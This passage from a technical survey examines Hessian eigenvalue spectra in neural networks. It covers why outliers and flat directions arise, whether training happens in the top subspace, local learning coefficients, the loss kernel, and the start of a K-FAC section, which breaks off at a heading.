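Methods that assume the weights are at a minimum can give misleading or undefined results when the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Suppose a unit eigenvector v has an eigenvalue of −50 and the weight vector θ has a component of 0.1 along it. The formula ½λ(vᵀθ)² then predicts that removing this component lowers the loss by 0.25. A method that ranks directions from the largest eigenvalue down would put v last, although the loss is very sensitive to it. Optimal brain surgeon has no best adjustment to the remaining weights, because the quadratic approximation keeps falling as the weights move further along v. The Laplace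 approximation, which elastic weight consolidation starts from, would need a Gaussian with negative variance.

In practice, both methods use the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix to avoid negative eigenvalues, but the slope of the training loss is still a problem unless they use the behavioural loss instead.

### Why spectra look like this

Class structure does not explain the whole spectrum. Arjevani points out that regression networks with a single output also have outliers, and that the number of outliers grows with the number of inputs. The large bulk also persists when there are far more examples than weights, so a shortage of data cannot explain it. Three papers from 2026 offer other explanations.

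Kühn and Rosenow trace the bulk to symmetries between layers. In a two-layer linear network, W₂W₁x, one can insert any invertible matrix M and its inverse, W₂M⁻¹MW₁x, without changing the output. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, the network has 460 weights and M has 400 entries, so at a minimum of the loss 400 eigenvalues are zero and 60 are not. Kühn and Rosenow then gradually changed the linear units into ReLUs, which breaks most of these symmetries. The zero eigenvalues rose with the square of the size of the change, but a small gap still separated them from the large ones, and their eigenvectors stayed almost entirely within the space spanned by the original 400 directions.

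For the image classifier with 410,880 weights, the linear model predicts 900 directions of high curvature and treats the rest as flat. Apart from the nine outliers, the top 900 eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the predicted flat directions, whereas a random vector would lie 99.8% within them. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in this network. But the network classified only 53% of images correctly, and the boundary between high-curvature and flat directions was this sharp only because the inputs had been rescaled so that 100 directions carried most of the variation. About 27,000 of the predicted flat directions come from the inputs' lack of variation rather than from symmetry.

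Symmetry directions are flat in the Hessian only where the slope is zero, but in the Gauss-Newton matrix they are flat everywhere, as in the two-weight network at a = b = ½. (Flatness of this kind does not mean that the weights are unused, since both weights in that network are needed.)

Arjevani looks for symmetries in the curvature itself, which can exist even when the weights have none. For example, a three-layer network with 18 parameters separates two clouds of points centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data unchanged, so at the solution, a change to the first layer has the same curvature as that change with its two columns swapped. Without the last layer's bias terms, several such symmetries make the nonzero eigenvalues fall into three pairs of equal values. Restoring the bias terms splits two of the pairs, and one of these becomes the two outliers.

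With 15 clouds, the symmetric reference is a nearby problem in which the centres are at right angles as seen from the origin. In that problem, one eigenvalue occurs 14 times. Moving the centres back to their original positions splits it into 14 separate outliers, which matches the C − 1 count for C = 15. The same approach covers regression and very small networks, but someone has to find a suitable reference for each new problem. The detailed analysis is mostly of three-layer networks on artificial data.

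Arjevani argues that weight symmetries account for only a vanishing share of the flat directions in most of the cases studied. Arjevani and Kühn and Rosenow could both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because Arjevani counts exact symmetries of the ReLU network, while Kühn and Rosenow rely on approximate ones inherited from a linear network.

*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap between large and small eigenvalues by the number of layers, using deep linear networks on data with equal variance in every direction. If the target uses r input directions and r output directions, weight changes that connect a used input to a used output can happen in any of the L layers, and the curvature from all L adds up. Changes that connect a used direction to an unused one get curvature from only one layer, so the first group of eigenvalues is L times as large as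 the second. The two-weight network is the smallest case, with depth 2 and a top eigenvalue of 2. In a three-layer network with r = 4, 10 inputs and 16 outputs, the theory predicts 16 large eigenvalues and 72 smaller ones, and the experiment found both groups with a ratio of about 3. The ratio also followed the depth in networks with tanh activations and two to seven layers.

This proves that a gap can arise without uneven data, but the title overstates the result. The number of large eigenvalues, r², depends on the task. A gap of a factor equal to the depth is also tiny compared with the factor of 62,000 measured in the CIFAR-10 classifier. Deng and colleagues also exclude the zero eigenvalues from the bulk, and these make up 832 of the 920 eigenvalues in their three-layer example.

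The best evidence for all three explanations comes from small or linear networks, where eigenvalues fall into clear groups. None of the explanations obviously predicts the smooth decline that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model. The very flat directions that symmetry should produce could still exist, with eigenvalues among the 98% that 1,200 Lanczos steps cannot resolve.

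## Testing what the high-curvature directions do

Class structure, symmetry and depth may explain how many large eigenvalues a network has, but not what the network uses the corresponding eigenvectors for. To find out, researchers have restricted training to the top eigenvectors, and have moved the weights along a direction to see which inputs' outputs change. They have also compared eigenvectors with properties measured separately, such as the sizes of the weights or the skills a model learns.

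### Gradients in a tiny subspace

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes each training step from a small random batch of examples. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured where the gradient points during SGD training. They computed the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian, where k is the number of classes, and split the gradient g over the whole training set into a part g_top in their span and a remainder. The share of the gradient in this top subspace is ‖g_top‖²/‖g‖².

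The share started small and soon rose to nearly 1, both in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The digit network has about 90,000 weights, so a random vector would have only about 0.01% of its squared length in ten chosen directions. The top subspace changed little after about the first 100 steps, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

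A small step −ηg, where η is the learning rate, lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If g_top is nearly all of g, a step along g_top alone should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen mostly in the top subspace. They also measured the same alignment by the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, which takes less compute. But this cosine was still 0.86 when they trained on random labels, so the alignment doesn't require the network to learn anything that generalizes.

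### Training with and without the top directions

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the suggestion. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 images of digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once a running average of ‖g_top‖/‖g‖ passed 0.95, they switched from SGD to either a version that kept only the part of each step inside the top subspace or a version that kept only the part outside it. They recomputed the subspace at every step.

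When steps were confined to the top subspace, the training loss stopped falling and eventually crept up. Removing the top subspace from each step took away most of the step, yet the loss fell as fast as in ordinary SGD. Nearly finished training does not explain these results, because at the switch the convolutional network was about 53% accurate and the transformer about 69%.

The gradient pointed into the top subspace because of noise from random batches. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradients computed on all the data, the alignment quickly dropped to nearly zero, and it returned when they switched back. The two methods followed almost the same path through weight space, so the alignment can't determine where training goes.

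Their two-weight example, L = ½(1000x² + y²), shows how this happens. The loss is a valley with steep walls along x and a gently sloping floor along y. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x. But x accounts for only 0.05 of the loss and y for the other 0.125, so an optimizer that can move only x cannot reduce the loss below 0.125.

SGD's movement along x cannot even be relied on to remove the 0.05 of loss due to x. In the example, each SGD step randomly adds 100xy to the loss or subtracts it, to imitate the differences between batches. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the next step takes x to either 0.004 or 0.014, and the average loss due to x rises from 0.05 to 0.053. The same step lowers the loss due to y by only 0.000025 on average, but those reductions accumulate over thousands of steps, while x only fluctuates around the valley floor.

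Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out when this happens for any quadratic loss. Steps confined to a set of eigenvectors lower the loss on average only if

η < 2Σλᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σλᵢ³cᵢ² + Σλᵢκᵢ²)

where cᵢ is the distance from the minimum along eigenvector i and κᵢ² is the variance of the gradient noise along it. (The printed formula has λᵢ⁴ instead of λᵢ³, but λᵢ³ is what follows from a quadratic loss.) At the point in the example, the limit is about 0.00008 for x and 0.4 for y, and the learning rate of 0.0001 lies between them. The argument for learning in the top subspace went wrong because it left out the noise term, which high curvature multiplies.

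Training on all the data at each step, instead of random batches, also produces alignment if the learning rate is large enough, because each step overshoots and the weights oscillate across the valley. Steps confined to the top subspace also failed to reduce the loss in this setting, and they failed with Adam, whose ordinary steps point much less into that subspace.

The top directions do have some use in training, though. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) removed the top subspace from the first step onward. A convolutional network trained without its top ten directions reached 42.3–42.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, against 42.0% for SGD. With larger learning rates, however, training often became unstable, because the largest eigenvalues kept growing instead of levelling off. In a fully connected network trained at a rate of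 0.1, removing 20 directions left accuracy between 20% and 33%, against 40.8% for SGD. Training confined to the top subspace also made some progress early on, between about steps 30 and 50.

These experiments test where the loss can still fall, not which directions the trained network relies on. In the valley, training has already brought x close to its best value, so adjusting x further can lower the loss only slightly, but moving x to 1 would raise it by about 500. A network can therefore depend on a direction even when training has little left to improve along it. Matveev and colleagues' small networks are consistent with this, since they recovered their performance from the part of the weights along top eigenvectors.

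### A different "bulk"

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) reports that training restricted to the "bulk" fails, while training restricted to everything outside it works about as well as ordinary training. This seems to be the opposite of what Song and colleagues found, but Belrose and Scherlis define the bulk differently.

The *training Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of the trained weights with respect to the initial weights. Its singular values measure how much training stretches or shrinks a small change to the initial weights. In a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, about 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1, and the matching directions before and after training were nearly identical. Training therefore left small changes along these directions almost unchanged. Belrose and Scherlis call these directions the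 bulk, whereas Song and colleagues use that term for everything outside the top few Hessian eigenvectors.

The two definitions of the bulk differ if the valley has a third weight, z, that doesn't affect the loss. Song and colleagues' bulk would contain y and z. If training follows the slope continuously for a time t, it multiplies the starting value along each eigenvector by e^(−λt), which goes to zero for x and y but is always 1 for z. The training Jacobian's bulk therefore contains only z. Both results hold because training y lowers the loss, while training z has no effect on it. In the 4,810-weight network, removing ten Hessian eigenvectors would leave 4,800 directions. Even if these included all 3,000 untouched directions, 1,800 would remain for learning.

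Belrose and Scherlis also moved the trained weights a distance of one along each singular vector and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Moving along bulk directions had almost no effect on predictions for test digits, but for images of random noise it had about as much effect as moving along the other directions.

The bulk depended strongly on the input images but only weakly on their labels. Networks trained on correct labels had similar bulks to networks trained on shuffled labels, so a direction outside the bulk may have nothing to do with telling digits apart.

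### Large weights and moving eigenvectors

If high-curvature directions consisted mostly of large weights, sorting the weights by size would roughly identify them. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do by reconstructing eigenvectors from the Hessian's products with random vectors. The method produced over 1,000 eigenvectors for networks with more than 10 million weights.

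They took the k largest weights and the top k eigenvectors, and measured the average share of each eigenvector's squared length that falls on those weights. This *overlap* would be k/P for random directions, where P is the number of weights. It was consistently higher in both a digit classifier with 7,030 weights and an image classifier with over 11 million, where it reached about 1,000 times the chance level.

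With 1,000 eigenvectors and 11 million weights, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.009%, so an overlap 1,000 times as large is still only about 9%. The other 91% of the eigenvectors' squared length would lie on smaller weights. The result supports some connection between weight size and curvature, which may help explain why magnitude pruning works, but sorting weights by size is a poor substitute for computing the eigenvectors.

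Mathematically, large weights and high curvature need not go together. In the network f(x) = abx with a = 2 and b = ½, the top eigenvector is proportional to (½, 2), so 94% of its squared length falls on b, the smaller weight. The connection must therefore come from how real networks are built and trained.

The optimizer also affects which weights the top eigenvectors involve. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) trained small fully connected networks on images of digits and clothing, with five random starts for each optimizer. They computed the top three eigenvectors about every 100 steps. To measure how many weights an eigenvector involves, they used the *inverse participation ratio*, the sum of the fourth powers of its entries, which is 1/n for a unit vector spread equally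 over n weights.

Under SGD, the ratio for the top eigenvector fell toward 0.00001, the value for a vector spread over all the network's weights. Under Adam, it rose to about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly ten weights. The top eigenvector also gradually stabilized under SGD, while under Adam it kept changing until it differed from its earlier direction about as much as the top eigenvectors of two randomly initialized networks differ from each other. These differences held for most batch sizes and learning rates, but not when training used all the data at every step.

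A high-curvature direction made of ten weights looks much easier to interpret than one made of 90,000, but if Adam's top eigenvector involves a different ten weights at a later checkpoint, an explanation of what the first ten do may no longer apply. Some of this movement may also mean very little, because when two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within their span gives another valid pair. When they are nearly equal, a small change in the Hessian can rotate the eigenvectors a long way while hardly moving their span, so it is safer to interpret the span than the individual eigenvectors.

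### Matching directions to skills

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for directions tied to particular skills by tracking how the loss changes along each direction. A model's average loss usually falls smoothly, which can hide sudden improvements on a few kinds of examples. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by token and by direction.

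It builds a set of directions from checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, it adds the top Hessian eigenvector at right angles to all the directions already in the set. Between consecutive checkpoints, the weights move by Δθ, and the change in the loss on token x due to direction b is approximately

(bᵀ∇L(x)) (bᵀΔθ) + ½λ(x, b)(bᵀΔθ)²

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on that token and λ(x, b) is the token's own curvature along b, which the method estimates from the average curvature. Adding up these changes gives a separate loss curve for every token and direction. POLCA then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes. Because of Song and colleagues' result, it first discards directions along which the average loss rose over training, since these probably reflect bouncing between the valley walls.

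The main test used a transformer with 9 million weights, trained to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the answer's digits by position, but not by whether they needed a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the highest share of carries in any group and counted the groups with a "hidden breakthrough". A group had one if its sharpest change came after the overall loss had levelled off.

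| Directions used to split the loss | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary loss curves) | 51.4% | 0% |
| The 50 largest single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Hessian eigenvectors, checkpoints in random order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| Hessian eigenvectors, checkpoints in order | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The random directions are the most informative comparison. Splitting the loss along them produced a group with 90% carries, so most of the success at isolating carries came from splitting the loss rather than from the choice of directions. Choosing directions by curvature made a much larger difference to finding late changes. Each share of carries is also the best result from many groups, which inflates the results of every method that splits the loss.

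They also applied POLCA to a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of these had at least one group of tokens that a simple grammatical pattern could describe. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them but rose for similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. These examples are promising, but they lack the comparison with random directions that was informative for arithmetic.

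POLCA also doesn't show that a skill depends on the direction used to identify it. It measures how the loss changed as the weights moved during training, and the trained model might still perform carries with that direction removed. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that one eigenvector may mix several concepts, and that the method needs frequent checkpoints and many Hessian computations, which would be hard to provide for a large model.

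### What a large eigenvalue supports

A large eigenvalue shows at least that a small move along its eigenvector noticeably raises the loss on the data used to compute the Hessian. In the networks Zakarin and Singh examined, the curvature in the top subspace came mostly from the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, so such a move also changes the network's outputs. We can therefore call the network sensitive to that direction.

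Showing that the network uses a direction takes more evidence than high curvature. As with single weights, the change in loss from ablating a direction depends on both the curvature and how much of the weight vector lies along that direction. If none does, ablation changes nothing, however large the eigenvalue.

To learn what a high-curvature direction does, we need to measure its effect on individual inputs, because the eigenvalue alone gives only an average over inputs. Suppose moving the weights along the direction changes the model's answers much more on sums with carries than on other sums, and steps of the same length in random directions don't do this. Then the direction has some specific connection with carrying.

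## Telling unused directions from rarely used ones

Most of a network's eigenvalues are close to zero, and many of the matching directions are probably unused. But a direction can also have low curvature because the sample was too small, because the loss rises only further from the current weights, because few inputs depend on the direction, or because the weights along it are large. Each of these explanations has its own check below. The checks use the behavioural loss, so a leftover slope can't distort the results.

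| Why curvature is near zero | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The function does not depend on the direction | Move a long way, correcting for drift, and compare outputs on new kinds of input | Forward passes, plus curvature products for each correction |
| The sample was too small | Measure the curvature along the direction on fresh examples | About two forward passes per example |
| The loss grows as the fourth power of the distance | Double the step and see whether the loss rises 4-fold or 16-fold | Two passes over the data |
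| Only a few inputs use the direction | Look at the highest curvatures on single inputs, not the average | About two forward passes per input, on a large sample |
| The weights along it are large | Measure steps as fractions of the weights | Almost none beyond the curvature itself |

### Why an eigenvalue can be close to zero

A direction can be flat for every possible input or only for the training inputs. In Kühn and Rosenow's image classifier with 410,880 weights, 383,232 of the predicted flat directions leave the simplified linear model's output unchanged for every input. The other 27,000 or so are flat only because some features barely vary in the training images, so these directions could matter for different images.

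A long straight step can also make an unused direction look used. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the step leaves the curve ab = 1, along which the loss stays constant, so the loss grows as t⁴. Correcting for drift after each step, as Huang and colleagues did, distinguishes a curved path of constant loss from a direction where no such path exists.

Arjevani finds that ReLU networks away from a minimum also have many directions of exactly zero curvature that do not come from symmetries of the whole network. These directions disappear when GELU, a smooth activation function, replaces the ReLU. The loss can still have a slope at such points, so moving along a zero-curvature direction can still change the loss.

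A matrix estimated from a small sample can have zero eigenvalues simply because there are too few examples. A sum of n gradients, each multiplied by its own transpose, has rank at most n. In a ten-class softmax classifier, each example adds at most nine independent gradients to the Gauss-Newton matrix, so 1,000 examples give at most 9,000 nonzero eigenvalues. In the 410,880-weight network, at least 401,880 eigenvalues would therefore be zero whatever the network had learned. Checking the same directions on new examples reveals this, because directions that are flat only because the sample was small need not be flat on a new sample.

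Averaging curvature over inputs hides rarely used directions. Suppose direction u has curvature 1 on every input, while direction v has curvature 100 on one input in 1,000 and zero on the rest. The average for v is 0.1, so v ranks below u, even though the inputs that use v are 100 times as sensitive to it as to u. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 90% chance of including none of those inputs, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance. When the sample includes none, v appears to have exactly zero curvature. The network may use directions like v for memorized passages, since each passage is rare.

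A direction can also have low curvature because it changes the output slightly across the whole input range. Liu (2026), in *Depth 4*, trained small networks with one input and one output to reproduce x² or sin(5x), then plotted how a small step along each eigenvector changed the curve. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to zero produced the fastest wiggles, which were not confined to one part of the curve. With squared error and a good fit, curvature is proportional to the average squared change in the output for a given step, so these wiggles must be small, but they still change the function.

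### Large weights and small curvature

At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the two-weight network computes the same function as at a = b = 1, but its top eigenvalue is 100.01 instead of 2. The curvature for weight a alone falls from 1 to 0.01, while the curvature for weight b rises to 100. Weight a therefore looks unimportant next to b, but deleting it still raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5. The product Fᵢwᵢ² remains 1 for both weights.

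The error is worse for directions that combine weights. The eigenvector with exactly zero curvature is now proportional to (10, −0.1), and the weight vector (10, 0.1) lies almost entirely along it. Ablating this direction leaves weights of about 0.002 and 0.2, and the loss rises to 0.4996, almost as high as if both weights were zero.

One fix is to measure each step as a fraction of the weight it changes. This multiplies the Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ by wᵢwⱼ, which gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]] at every point on ab = 1, with eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The weight vector becomes (1, 1), which correctly lies along the steep direction. This works when two networks differ only in how their weights are scaled, but not in general when a symmetry mixes weights with one another, as in the matrices of an attention head.

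### Counting directions by volume

The *local learning coefficient* avoids the scaling problem by counting directions regardless of their steepness. It comes from *singular learning theory*, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which different parameters can give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's learning coefficient to the neighbourhood of a single trained network in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

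Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at the trained weights. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient and m, a whole number called the *multiplicity*, is 1 in simple cases. For a single weight with loss ½κw², the permitted range is |w| ≤ √(2ε/κ), so its length shrinks as ε^½. The curvature κ changes the constant c but not the exponent. A direction with curvature therefore adds ½ to λ, however small that curvature is. As *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes, a direction along which the loss rises as w⁴ adds ¼, and an unused one adds nothing.

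Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues explain that λ equals half the rank of the Hessian when the loss is locally a sum of quadratic terms and the remaining directions don't affect it. More generally, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the rank is at most 2λ at local minima of analytic losses. Their proof changes coordinates so that the loss becomes a sum of r squares, where r is the rank, plus a remainder that is never negative and has no quadratic part. The squares alone would give λ = r/2. Adding the remainder can only shrink the low-loss region, so λ is at least r/2.

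A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches or shrinks small volumes by bounded factors, so it does not change the exponent λ. In the two-weight network, if we use ab and a as coordinates, the loss is quadratic in ab and does not depend on a when ab is fixed. λ is therefore ½ both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1.

The simplest case in which the rank and the coefficient disagree is L = a²b², an example in *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians. Apart from a constant factor, this is the loss of the two-weight network when the target output is zero. The second derivatives are 2b², 4ab and 2a², so at the origin the Hessian is zero and its rank is 0. The loss is below ε wherever |ab| < √ε, a cross-shaped region around the two axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area of this region is

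V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

so λ = ½ and m = 2. Moving a alone or b alone changes nothing, but moving both does.

Testing one direction at a time can therefore give the wrong total. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives a direction a contribution of 1/β if the loss grows as the β-th power of distance along it. At the origin of a²b², both axes would contribute zero, although λ is ½. At a = b = 1 in the original network, the steep eigenvector would contribute ½ and the flat one ¼. Their sum of ¾ exceeds the true λ of ½ because the free path is curved.

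One of Muta and Imaizumi's worked examples is a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, whose task is to copy one input to one output. The task needs only one hidden unit, so the other is spare. There are three ways for the spare unit to have no effect on the output, and they give the same function but different ranks and coefficients.

| Spare unit's incoming weights | Spare unit's outgoing weights | Hessian rank | 2λ |
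|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | Not all zero | 14 | 14 |
| Not all zero | All zero | 21 | 21 |
| All zero | All zero | 12 | 14 |

Deleting the spare unit would not change the network's output in any of these cases. Neither the rank nor the coefficient counts only the directions a network uses, since both also count ways that changing an idle part could affect the output.

### How small a loss counts as zero

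The definition of λ takes ε to zero, which corresponds to having unlimited data. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argue that this is too strict for interpretability, because a trained network is an algorithm plus some noise, and anyone studying it wants to count networks that do nearly the same thing. They keep ε finite and define

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε

They then define the *effective parameter count* as N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε), where the subscript means that the loss is the behavioural loss.

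Their example is a single weight with L = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. At losses far below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2√ε/c and λ(ε) is ½. At losses far above c⁴, the quartic term dominates, V(ε) ≈ 2ε^¼ and λ(ε) is ¼. (The paper puts the change at c^¼, which for c = 0.1 would be 0.56 instead of 0.0001. It also prints c² where the first volume needs c.)

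Since V is 2w at the edge of the permitted range, λ(ε) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²). With c = 0.1, this gives:

| Permitted loss ε | Largest permitted w | λ(ε) | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0.009 | 0.3 | 0.263 | 0.53 |

The curvature at w = 0 is 0.02 in every row, so it cannot show this change.

How to choose ε remains an open problem. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues suggest basing it on the question being studied. For example, someone comparing networks trained from different random starts could base ε on the variation between them.

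The choice also determines whether a rare use counts. If weights can move a distance of at most 1, the loss along a direction with average curvature κ never exceeds ½κ, so the direction stops counting as used when ε is larger than that. Direction u from the earlier example counts up to ε = 0.5, but v counts only up to 0.05. At ε = 0.1, v would look unused, just like a direction with curvature 0.1 on every input.

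Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues conjecture that a representation unaffected by any change of parameterization would need N_eff parameters. Muta and Imaizumi's linear network is a problem for this conjecture because its count as ε goes to zero is 14 or 21, depending on how the spare unit is switched off, even though the function is the same. A representation unaffected by that difference would need the same number of parameters in both cases.

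### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Directly measuring a volume in millions of dimensions is infeasible, so Lau and colleagues move the weights randomly near their trained values θ*. Gradient steps pull the weights toward low loss, while a spring-like force of stiffness γ pulls them back toward θ*. The estimate is computed from the average rise in loss. In the version below, n is the number of training examples, β is 1/log n and η is the step size.

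```
θ = θ*
repeat for the chosen number of steps:
    B = random batch of examples
    record the loss on B
    θ = θ + (η/2) [γ(θ* − θ) − nβ × (gradient of the loss on B)]
          + random noise with variance η in each weight
discard the early records
estimate of λ = nβ × (average recorded loss − loss at θ*)
```

The method works because the weights can move further in flatter directions. If the loss is L = ½κw² and the spring holding w near its starting point is weak, w has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(nβκ). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½ for any κ. For L = w⁴, the same calculation gives ¼.

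With a stronger spring, the estimate depends on curvature again. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* shows that, for a quadratic loss, its version of the estimate is half a "soft rank". Each direction with curvature well above a threshold adds nearly ½, and each one well below it adds almost nothing. If the threshold were 0.1, u would contribute about 0.45 and v 0.25. The sampler's settings therefore determine a loss scale, even if nobody chose one deliberately.

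Lau and colleagues found that their estimates of the coefficient agreed with theory for linear networks of up to 100 million weights. Estimates for the largest networks took 50,000 steps with 500 examples each, equivalent to 25 passes through a dataset of a million examples. The theoretical values were the lowest coefficient over all perfect solutions, which may differ from the coefficient at the solution they tested. *From Global to Local* (2025) gives a way to compute exact values at randomly generated solutions. For the image classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used 2,000 to 3,000 steps per checkpoint. The true value for ResNet18 is unknown, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar networks.

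The step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights don't wander far enough and the estimate is too low, while a step that is too large makes the estimate too high or the calculation blow up. Lau and colleagues recommend tuning it until a numerical-accuracy score called the acceptance probability is between 0.9 and 0.95. (They print the adjustment the wrong way round. A score below this range calls for a smaller step.)

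The estimate can also turn negative if the weights move to a lower loss than where they started. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that on a straight slope with no curvature, the usual estimate is negative, while an alternative based on the variance of the loss is positive by the same amount. The behavioural loss avoids this problem because the trained weights are its minimum. The variance method also measures noise from random batches, which made up 77.5% of the measured variance partway through training in Cai's digit classifiers.

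*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures volume using KL divergence instead of the training loss. This works far from a minimum and needs only a few samples, whereas the random walk needs many passes through the data.

### The loss kernel

The learning coefficient gives one total for all inputs. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use much the same random walk but record the loss on each input separately. Their *loss kernel* is a table of the covariance between each pair of inputs' losses during the walk. A high value means that the same weight changes tend to affect both inputs. If two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses is zero.

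Recording inputs separately can reveal rare uses that an average would hide. The average curvature along v is a tenth of that along u, so with a weak spring the variance of the weights along v is ten times that along u. On an input that uses v, the average rise in loss from movement along v is then 1,000 times the rise from movement along u on any input. This ratio holds only while the loss stays quadratic, but it explains why a small group of inputs can stand out.

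Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97. Among 10,000 problems, addition and division formed separate clusters, and covariances between the two tasks were close to zero. A small third cluster contained the division problems with a dividend of zero, for which the answer is always zero. If all dividends are equally common, these make up about half a percent of the problems.

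They also applied the kernel to the image classifier Inception-v1, using 10,000 photographs. The resulting map separated animals from objects and showed smaller groups such as dogs, primates and musical instruments. This grouping roughly matched a standard dictionary hierarchy of the categories. Computing the kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

The kernel groups inputs but does not identify the weight directions they share. Its results also depend on the strength of the spring. A shared response to random changes does not prove that the network handles two inputs by the same mechanism.

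### Comparing the coefficient with Hessian measures

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracks several measures while a small two-layer language model trains. The model first learns common word pairs, then longer phrases, then how to continue repeated sequences.

The *trace* of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, did best among the curvature measures. It showed some of the same transitions as the learning coefficient but missed the one after the phrase stage, and it kept rising late in training when the coefficient had mostly levelled off. The agreement is meaningful because the trace is computed from second derivatives at a single point, while the coefficient is computed from losses at many nearby points. The trace of the Fisher matrix gave a similar but noisier curve.

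In theory, the rank should be closest to the coefficient, but it did not clearly show any of the transitions. Counting nonzero eigenvalues requires a threshold, and the spectrum had no obvious gap for one. One version counted eigenvalues above 500 (the largest in training was about 5,000), another counted those above 7% of the current largest, and the two gave different curves. Both thresholds exclude nearly all the small eigenvalues that this section is about, and each estimate used only three data samples and one random vector, so the experiment is weak evidence about the true rank.

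Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ to decide how many eigenvalues to keep. In small GELU networks, the estimated 2λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. The results were unclear in ReLU networks, which their proof does not cover.

| Measure | Computation in these experiments | Hardest setting to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 50 random vectors, each multiplied by a Hessian from 100 data samples | None that mattered much |
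| Fisher trace | 5 random vectors and 30 samples of text, generated afresh by the model at each checkpoint | None reported |
| Hessian rank | About 100 Hessian-vector products per random vector | Threshold for "zero" |
| Local learning coefficient | 2,000 to 50,000 gradient steps on small batches | Step size |
| Loss kernel | A similar random walk, plus a forward pass on every input of interest at each saved point | Strength of the spring |

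Sampling can still take less computation than a curvature approximation when only a few estimates are needed. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares a sampling method with a refined version of K-FAC for estimating how training examples affect a model's outputs. Fitting the K-FAC matrices takes a lot of time and disk space, especially for larger models, but each estimate after that takes little computation.

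## Building a Kronecker-factored eigenbasis for a layer

K-FAC gives a complete set of weight directions for one layer, each with an estimated curvature. By comparison, the Lanczos algorithm finds only a network's directions of highest curvature, and the learning coefficient counts directions without identifying them. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training, and researchers have since used it to decompose weight matrices.

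### From one gradient to two matrices

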